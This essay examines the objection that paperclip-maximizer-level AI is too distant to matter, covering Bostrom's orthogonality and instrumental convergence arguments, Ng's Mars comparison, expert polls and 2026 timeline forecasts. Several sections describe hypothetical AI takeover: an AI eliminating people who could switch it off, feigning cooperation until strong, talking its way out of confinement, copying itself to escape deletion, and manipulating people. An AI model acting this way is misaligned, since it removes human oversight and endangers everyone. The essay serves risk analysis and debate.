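# Is AI with the power of the paperclip scenario too far off to matter?

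## What the objection says about the paperclip scenario

The paperclip scenario is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI far more capable than any person has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and pursues it until it has turned the Earth and then much of space into paperclips and paperclip factories. Bostrom uses the example to illustrate a wider worry that people might build a machine with great power and a goal that leaves no room for them. He does not expect this to happen with actual paperclips.

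Some critics reply that an AI that intelligent could not have such a stupid goal. Others accept that such an AI could exist but argue that nobody will be able to build one with the necessary power for a very long time, so there is nothing to do about it yet. This is the distance objection. Its best-known short version comes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

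### A clever machine with a trivial goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, so a chess computer does not qualify. The mistake leaves the machine with making paperclips as its top goal, and it starts converting the planet into places to make them. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI that manages production in a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and it uses up the Earth, and after that more and more of space, to make them.

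*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is a reply to many people's first thought about the scenario, which is that such an intelligent mind would notice that paperclips are not worth a planet. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill serves any end equally well. A superhuman AI could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like that than one with humanlike values.

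Bostrom acknowledges that the thesis has limits. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about what is logically possible, so engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence might still not know how to give it the goal they had chosen.

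The argument that a trivial goal could threaten the planet also relies on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because those help with almost anything. These intermediate goals include staying in existence and, most important for the paperclip scenario, acquiring resources. With good enough technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into computers, factories, defences or copies of itself, so having more of them helps with almost any goal. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) applies this to a machine trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The machine would seek the resources that people depend on, and it would correctly see that people object, which makes them a threat to the project.

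A modest goal may not remove the problem. Bostrom considers an AI that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again. Each further test adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the AI and it has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

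The claim about "almost any goal" has exceptions. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points to goals that are easy to satisfy completely or that concern only the near future, and to systems that push towards an outcome without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. Bostrom names another exception, which bears directly on the distance objection. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may often find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. So a paperclip AI of modest abilities might serve its goal best by running one factory well, and its incentive to take over the planet would grow with its ability to do so.

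### Why the goal alone predicts no catastrophe

Suppose someone writes a program today whose only goal is to make paperclips and which controls only one wire-bending machine. It makes paperclips until the wire runs out or someone turns it off. The program is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, but it puts nobody in danger.

Bostrom's paperclip scenario explicitly requires the AI to have power as well as a goal. The superintelligence in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014) wants to maximize paperclips and is also "powerful enough to get its way". It has reason to eliminate the people who might switch it off, and to use the atoms in their bodies, only if both are true. In a passage from the 2014 book, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI cooperates with people while it is weak and turns on them once it is strong enough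 to win, which it can do without any change in its goal.

Writers who have analyzed Bostrom's argument also list power as a separate step. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Gregor Betz's map of the book's central argument, includes the orthogonality thesis and a separate premise called "Superpower", which states that the AI has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. Grace's outline of the basic case for risk puts the ability to take control of the future in its third step, after the claims that superhuman AI will have goals and that those goals will be bad. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the part of the book that contains the paperclip factory, notes that disasters of this type presuppose a great deal of success, since somebody must first have built an agent of unprecedented competence.

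The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* restates Bostrom's case as numbered premises and a conclusion that such an agent is likely "in the foreseeable future". Someone could accept every premise about goals and resources and still reject that timing.

### The objection in numbered premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote three arguments that sceptics usually make in interviews and opinion pieces as premises and conclusions, so that readers could see which step each argument depended on. The distance objection is also clearer in this form.

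1. The paperclip catastrophe requires an AI with power over matter on a huge scale.
2. AI with that power is decades or centuries away.
3. A danger so distant does not call for action now.
4. Therefore the paperclip scenario does not call for action now.

None of these lines is about what an AI would want. A defender of the objection can fully accept both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a superintelligence with almost any goal would try to take the world's resources. Muehlhauser and Bostrom treat the two disputes separately for this reason. They use orthogonality against people who expect greater intelligence to bring better morals. When they answer the objection that "we are too far from the transition" to work on it, they argue about incentives and preparation instead.

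It is hard to deny that the literal scenario requires an AI with power over matter. To turn the planet into paperclips, the AI would need mines, smelters, power stations and factories. Since the story ends without people, it would eventually have to build and repair all of these without human workers.

The premise about dates is an imprecise empirical forecast, since "decades" and "centuries" are very different answers. A forecaster who thinks AI this powerful will probably take a century may still see some chance of it within twenty years. How much that chance matters depends on the premise about action, which is partly a value judgement and partly a claim about how long preparation takes. A danger thirty years away is already urgent if making powerful AI safe takes thirty years of work, but waiting looks sensible if it takes only two.

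### Three abilities that can arrive at different times

"Power" can mean several things in this debate. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales borrows a broad definition of power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money or energy technology. This definition is too broad to use for estimating when AI will have the power the scenario requires. The objection that such AI is too far off is easier to assess if we separate three abilities.

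**Outthinking people** means reasoning, planning or inventing better than they do. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 150 years. The proof was superhuman work in one field, but it didn't give any AI control of any mines.

**Power to escape control** is the ability to act against human wishes without being stopped. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a superintelligence that is confined to an isolated computer, can communicate only through text, and persuades its handlers to let it out. The handlers may still recapture it. It has the power to escape control if it can prevent that, for example by spreading copies of itself across so many computers that nobody can find and delete them all.

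**Power over matter** is the ability to mine, generate energy, manufacture and build at large scale without human help. An AI with this power could dig iron ore, make steel, build excavators from it and use them to dig more ore.

Any of the three could come without the others. A country might one day have mines and factories run entirely by AI that is no cleverer than a good engineer and has a working off switch. Or an AI might permanently escape its developers but still need people to keep the electricity on, because robots couldn't yet do that.

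Bostrom tends to put the three dates close together. In the 2003 paper, he allows that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take days, and he expects the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. One of these is molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build objects by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. If he is right, an AI that outthinks people would soon have everything else the scenario requires. Much of the distance objection's appeal comes from doubting this. A person can expect machines to outthink the best scientists within a few years and still expect the mines and factories to take until the end of the century.

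The 2014 book makes a similar distinction. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to its sixth chapter, Bostrom says an AI has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking, social manipulation or technology research only if it is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. But he also describes a second threshold, the abilities a patient, united and unopposed agent would need to eventually take over much of the reachable universe. That threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence is already enough to pass it. So superhuman intelligence may not be necessary for remaking the physical world, given enough time and no opposition. Those are large conditions, and the distance objection is about the first, having enough time.

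The usual terms for advanced AI do not match these abilities exactly, so forecasts that use them are easy to misread. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the tasks people can. Swoboda and colleagues describe it as performing well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do, but definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. A forecast of AGI that covers only desk work therefore gives little information about when machines could run a steelworks. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition covers only thinking, as does the one in *Superintelligence*, which refers to "cognitive performance". Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, so AI that people fully control could qualify.

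### Which premise each reply attacks

One kind of reply disputes the forecast, arguing that AI will gain power over matter sooner. In 2003 Bostrom saw no good reason to treat as negligible the chance of superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive, and he expected molecular manufacturing to follow quickly. The technical disputes over computer chips, robots and the growth of automated factories are mostly about this timing, and defenders of the objection argue for later dates than their opponents do.

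Other opponents of the objection accept that AI's power over matter is far off, but deny that a catastrophe has to wait for it. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom says that the danger lies in a machine's mind, not its body. A superintelligence with no physical means might manipulate people into doing its bidding or into giving it the means to build its own infrastructure. People could then lose control of the future while still doing all the physical work. This reply treats that loss of control as the catastrophe, since the actual paperclips may come much later or never. It also has to show that outthinking people would give a machine the power to escape their control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this, because they distinguish intelligence from power.

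Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that even if such AI is far off, its distance does not excuse waiting. They argue that economic incentives favour fast development over safe development and that scientists' curiosity can override caution, and they list research that could start now on confining powerful AI and specifying its goals. Bostrom's 2003 paper adds that, because the stakes are so large, superintelligence would deserve serious thought even if there were only a small probability of its arriving soon.

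## Andrew Ng's Mars comparison and the record of forecasts since

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in a few hundred years people may have colonized Mars and pollution there may be killing them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) quotes the full remark, which is more tentative than the slogan it became. Ng thought some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", and he said he didn't know. He worried more about jobs, because he expected smart machines to displace workers in many fields much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers.

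Ng's remark contains two arguments, one about the date and one that he can't think of anything useful to do about the problem. The second could be true even if the date were close. A commenter under the post said roughly that people were arguing with Ng about how soon such AI might come and whether it would resemble the films, but nobody had addressed his objection that he saw no fruitful open problem.

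Ng gave technical reasons in a Quora answer to the question *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* He wrote that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. The supply of labelled data limits that method, and he saw no realistic path from it to AI that threatens humanity. He was excited about unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, but said that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. He thought fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

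The part about labels is out of date, since today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. The answer was also in tension with itself from the start, because nobody can be confident that a breakthrough is centuries away if its timing can't be predicted.

Many other sceptics have made the same argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts objections to AI risk into six categories. The first covers objections about priorities and begins with "Too Far", the claim that superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years off and that any effort spent on them now is wasted. Ng's remarks also fit several other entries in that category, including the lack of an obvious path from current AI to AGI and the greater urgency of short-term problems. His complaint that there is nothing productive to do belongs in a different category, under "AI Safety Can't be Done Today".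 Yampolskiy replies briefly to "Too Far" that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the AI, and that the AI may come earlier than expected.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) put the objection first again in a longer survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*. They list it under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion" and name Ng as someone who holds it. They classify the sceptics' arguments by type of error, so the survey is a better guide to what sceptics have said than to whether they are right.

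### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. The AAAI is a scientific society that elects its fellows from among established researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, 41% of those he asked. None chose "in the next 10 years", six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

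Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that definition, 92.5% of the fellows did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and he concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

One of the 54, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected. He had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, while Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also compared Etzioni's reasoning to dismissing climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away, and said his headline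 could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

They were right about the inference, and the poll had two further problems as evidence for the distance objection. The answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000, so it puts Russell in the same group as Ng. The poll also recorded only a single choice from each fellow, not the probabilities behind it. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years should have answered "more than 25 years", because that was still the more likely outcome.

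One result of the poll has held up. The ten-year window has closed, and even the forecasters who expect superintelligence soonest still put it slightly in the future.

Dafoe and Russell's historical example is weaker evidence than it looks. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford described the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an eminent expert can underestimate a technology, but not how often experts do so, and it would be easy to list technologies that experts promised and nobody delivered. Etzioni replied that they all agreed on judging the risk by data and that "time will tell".

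### How long the remedy takes

Russell answered Ng directly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), arguing that when to start worrying about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long it takes to prepare a solution. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start work on a defence at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say beforehand how long it would take to build.

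Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading. It sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He compares that effort to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe once they arrive.

Astronomers would know when the asteroid was due, which is an important difference from AI. To see how much uncertainty about the date matters, suppose people think a danger has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30, and a 90% chance within 90. (This is a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number of years.) Suppose also that the remedy takes 20 years of work. If the danger were certain to arrive in year 30, work could start in year 10 and finish just in time. The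 table gives the chance that the danger arrives before the work is finished when the date is uncertain, along with two variations.

| Work starts | Danger around year 30, remedy takes 20 years | Danger around year 30, remedy takes 2 years | Danger around year 300, remedy takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| In 10 years | 50% | 14% | 0.4% |
| In 20 years | 63% | 36% | 0.9% |

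If a remedy takes 20 years, starting in year 10 leaves a 50% chance of finishing too late. Starting now still leaves a 32% chance, so on these numbers work should have started some years ago.

Even in the column for the two-year remedy, waiting ten years raises the chance of being too late from almost nothing to 14%. The calculation assumes that nobody sees the danger coming. If people could count on two years' warning, they could wait for it and lose nothing. The case for waiting therefore depends on getting at least as much warning as the remedy takes, and a distant expected date doesn't guarantee that.

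The last column uses a date like Ng's, with the spread widened in proportion, and it supports his view. If the danger is around 300 years away, waiting a decade adds about 0.3 percentage points of risk. Russell's argument therefore doesn't refute someone who is confident that the danger is centuries off, but it does show how confident that person has to be. For someone who gives the 300-year forecast a 90% chance and the 30-year one a 10% chance, waiting ten years adds about two percentage points. That seems like a lot of risk to accept, when the danger could kill everyone, in exchange for not funding some research for a decade.

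### Whether early work is wasted

All of this assumes that early work helps. Michael Littman, a computer scientist whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, denied this in a 2015 interview. He said that proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI was like designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He didn't mind people raising awareness or mapping out possibilities, but he considered serious study of AGI safety futile without an understanding of AGI. His objection is a more precise version of Ng's complaint that there is nothing productive to do.

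Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers have published a great many papers. This shows that people can do such work, but not that it will apply to a superintelligence. Their better reply is that AI is already in use, so designers can work on safety and capability at the same time.

Littman's point has some merit. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, accepts that safety research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that the systems they experiment on resemble the ones that will matter. Someone who spent 2015 designing safeguards for the supervised systems Ng described would probably have had to redo much of that work for today's AI agents.

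McAleese nevertheless guesses that the alignment problem, getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, would take about 50 years to solve. He starts from a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause a catastrophe and assumes that each year of research removes about one percentage point. Both numbers are guesses, and he only hopes to be within a factor of ten. Waiting looks much more reasonable if the true figure is five years than if it is 50.

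In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks which kinds of work are worth more early and which late. One reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing from a distance what the problem will require. One reason to start early is serial depth. Some research depends on the results of earlier research, so hiring ten times as many people at the last minute doesn't make it ten times as fast. Early effort can also recruit and train the people who will do the later work, and a field's direction is easier to change while the field is small. Ord recommends putting more of the early effort into growing the field and setting its course. Littman could accept most of that, since it doesn't require anyone to design the airbag yet.

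Littman's objection is also weaker than it was in 2015, because researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on, though superintelligence might still use quite different methods. If Littman were right, and useful work on a remedy that takes 20 years could not begin until five years before the danger, the remedy would arrive 15 years late. That would be a reason to slow the technology down rather than relax, and people would have to arrange the slowdown in advance.

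### How recent forecasts have fared

Whether Ng's date was reasonable is partly an empirical question, and forecasters have since made many predictions precise enough to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

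| What Todd checked | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
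| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more bullish than most but still far too low. The most striking miss was in mathematics. Todd gave a 7% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The researchers in the 2024 survey, who had all published at top conferences, gave a median date that was about 28 years too late. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) did somewhat better on an easier question. Their median was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

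Todd offers two explanations. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasters, including him, predicted a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. Scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be quite close to reaching a high one.

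These results should be discounted somewhat. Todd has argued publicly since March 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a real possibility, so a finding that others were too cautious supports his own view. Several of the comparisons also reflect the same surprise, since better models both score higher and bring in more revenue. And most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which matters a great deal for the paperclip scenario.

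### When experts expect AGI

The best recent survey of longer-range dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled a panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

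The years are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These dates are much later than the ones AI companies talk about and much earlier than Ng's. A 20-year remedy started today would be ready at the end of 2046. The panel's numbers imply roughly a one-in-three chance that AGI will have arrived by then, which is close to the invented example above.

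The same panel also made a shorter-term forecast about AI's ability to complete software tasks. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, estimates how long a task can be, in human expert time, before an AI's success rate falls below 80%. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the forecasters had expected to take about eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

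Most of the misses so far have been forecasts that were too late, which is a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier. But an error like that doesn't show that 2050 is too late a date for AGI, because the panel may judge well how far tests are from real work even if it predicts test results badly.

### The AI Futures Project's three updates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress. Its members regularly publish updated forecasts of when AI will reach three milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough at AI research as a whole that the company would prefer its AIs alone to the best human researchers without any AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as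 good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

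*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed the forecast dates little but improved the method by adding two ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2, an excess over 1 that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to spring 2028. The group also judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

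They express general ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks so people can compare models that took different tests. In August they put the current level at 161, rising by 15 points a year. In November, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That is most of a year's expected progress in three months, though a single strong model can score above the trend before later models return to it.

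The latest update, published on 10 November, forecasts much faster progress. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

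Even with its most aggressive settings, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A result that surprising may mean that the model underestimated the pace of progress, or that somebody has misread the evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have misread it. One reason is that a company whose researchers become more productive would sensibly give them more computers for experiments, and the extra computers would then explain some of the acceleration. The other is that AI seems to speed researchers up too little to explain the rest. Tadepalli had earlier calculated that attributing nearly all the acceleration to AI labour would require each researcher to work about seven times as fast. On the same model, a company with that speed-up would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When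 OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier models instead of going back to the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher, and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

This is a good objection to the factor of 1.7, although it uses answers from one company to correct an estimate about another. Tadepalli himself expects the true speed-up to be somewhat above 1.12. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between, putting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He thinks it would clearly be a mistake to treat superintelligence that year as a negligible possibility.

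Some of the large gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's comes from differences in timing, definitions and assumptions. The panel answered six months before METR's report. It also counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale at a limited price and most of the panel is convinced, while the AI Futures Project counts a system that exists inside a company and assumes development at full speed. Even after allowing for these differences, well-informed people disagree by decades. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that they are right to be unsure, because there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date, and that plans should take the whole range of dates seriously. That range no longer leaves much room for Ng's thousands of years, at least for thinking machines.

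### Forecasts of desk work

Almost all of these forecasts concern work that someone can do at a computer. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical occupations. Top-expert-dominating AI only has to match experts at cognitive tasks, and a model can reach 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index without controlling anything physical.

In the August update, Lifland shortened the expected time between automated coding and superintelligence, partly to allow for AI that automates the production of computer hardware and the wider economy. Brendan Halstead noted that the group's model leaves out automated hardware research. Neither estimated when machines could run a steelworks by themselves.

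Mowshowitz distinguishes three dates: when an AI gains a given capability, when it has an impact in the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The record since 2015 is mostly about the first. A sceptic who doubts that physical impact is near can point to the flat GDP and employment figures. Among sceptics, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who estimate under 1% by 2043, and Rodney Brooks, who argues that capable robots are far off, do take physical work into account.

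## Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of under 1% by 2043

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, ran an essay contest on how likely AGI is to arrive by 2043. The judges' answers ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) answered 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*.

Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate on possible successors to the transistor, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They think AGI is possible and dangerous enough to worry about today, and they disagree with the judges only about when it will arrive. They give the most explicit numerical case for the distance objection's second premise, that AI with the necessary power is decades away.

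The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI, and it is much stricter than the usual sense of transformative AI. They put human cost at $25 an hour, which has to cover computing, a share of the training costs and a robot body where the job needs one. They also require the AI to be in large-scale use by the deadline. A machine that is as intelligent as any person, advises governments and writes best-selling books doesn't count if it costs too much to run. Their definition also covers physical jobs, unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's, so that panel's dates and the 0.4% are forecasts of different things.

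### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten things that all have to happen, estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the chances. Their figures for 2100 multiply to 41%.

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Running product | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% | not needed |
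| Running the AI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past the deadline | 70% | 0.7% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.7% | 95% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
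| An economic depression doesn't | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 60% for algorithms reflects past disappointments. They list 31 predicted dates for self-driving cars, going back to 1940, and judge 27 too optimistic and four still undecided. One of the 27 is 2019, predicted in 2016 by Baidu's chief scientist (then Ng). They argue that if driving is taking this long, a job with little training data, such as summer camp counsellor, will be much harder.

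The second step is about practice. People learn most jobs by doing them, one attempt after another, and learning a complex profession takes 20 to 30 years from birth. If an AI chef has to bake a hundred soufflés one at a time, learning from each, it can't finish any faster than a human chef. If the first human-level learners appeared shortly before 2043 and had to learn this way, AI chemists and lawyers would be ready in about 2073. Possible shortcuts include realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many copies that practise in parallel and pool what they learn.

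The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, which is near the top of the range that earlier researchers had considered. That much computing would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023, so the cost has to fall by a factor of around 100,000. They expect better chips to cut it by a factor of 10 to 100, and the rest has to come from AI needing much less computing than a brain. Since nobody knows how much AI will need, they spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from at most 1/100,000 of a brain's computing to at least 100,000 times a brain's computing. Nearly all of the 16% comes from the two lowest possibilities, in which AI needs less than about a thousandth of a brain's computing.

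The figures for robots and for chips and power mostly reflect how long it takes to build factories and power stations. The last five steps concern interruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, most likely over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, which leaves a 70% chance of no such delay from war. Their estimates of the risks of interruption are high partly because they expect transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, to come in the last five years, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates of these risks.

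### The first three steps compared with today's AI

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, couldn't learn continuously and had little ability to plan or reflect. They didn't expect further scaling of such models to lead to AGI without new breakthroughs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use AI, it now has an "automated research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This system and this year's mathematical proofs make it hard to believe that the algorithms for most desk work are still missing. Their definition of AGI covers nearly all valuable tasks, though, and many of those require physical work.

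AI has also found ways around slow practice in some fields. Today's models learned to write software without 20 years of practice, by training on recorded text and then on huge numbers of problems that many copies can attempt in parallel, with a computer checking the answers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought shortcuts like these were more likely than not to fall short. But they also suggested that AI might improve quickly where practice is easy to simulate and slowly where each lesson requires real-world experience, and progress since then fits that description quite well.

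Their estimate looks worst on cost. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time per person per day. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If the average lies between those figures, an hour of agent time costs between $24 and $280. That may be well above the $25 limit, but it is roughly a thousandth or less of their lowest price for a brain-sized AI.

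An hour of agent time isn't the same as an hour of human work, since agents are very fast at some tasks and fail at others. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Still, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put half their probability on AI that needs more computing than a brain, and that half now looks wrong for desk work.

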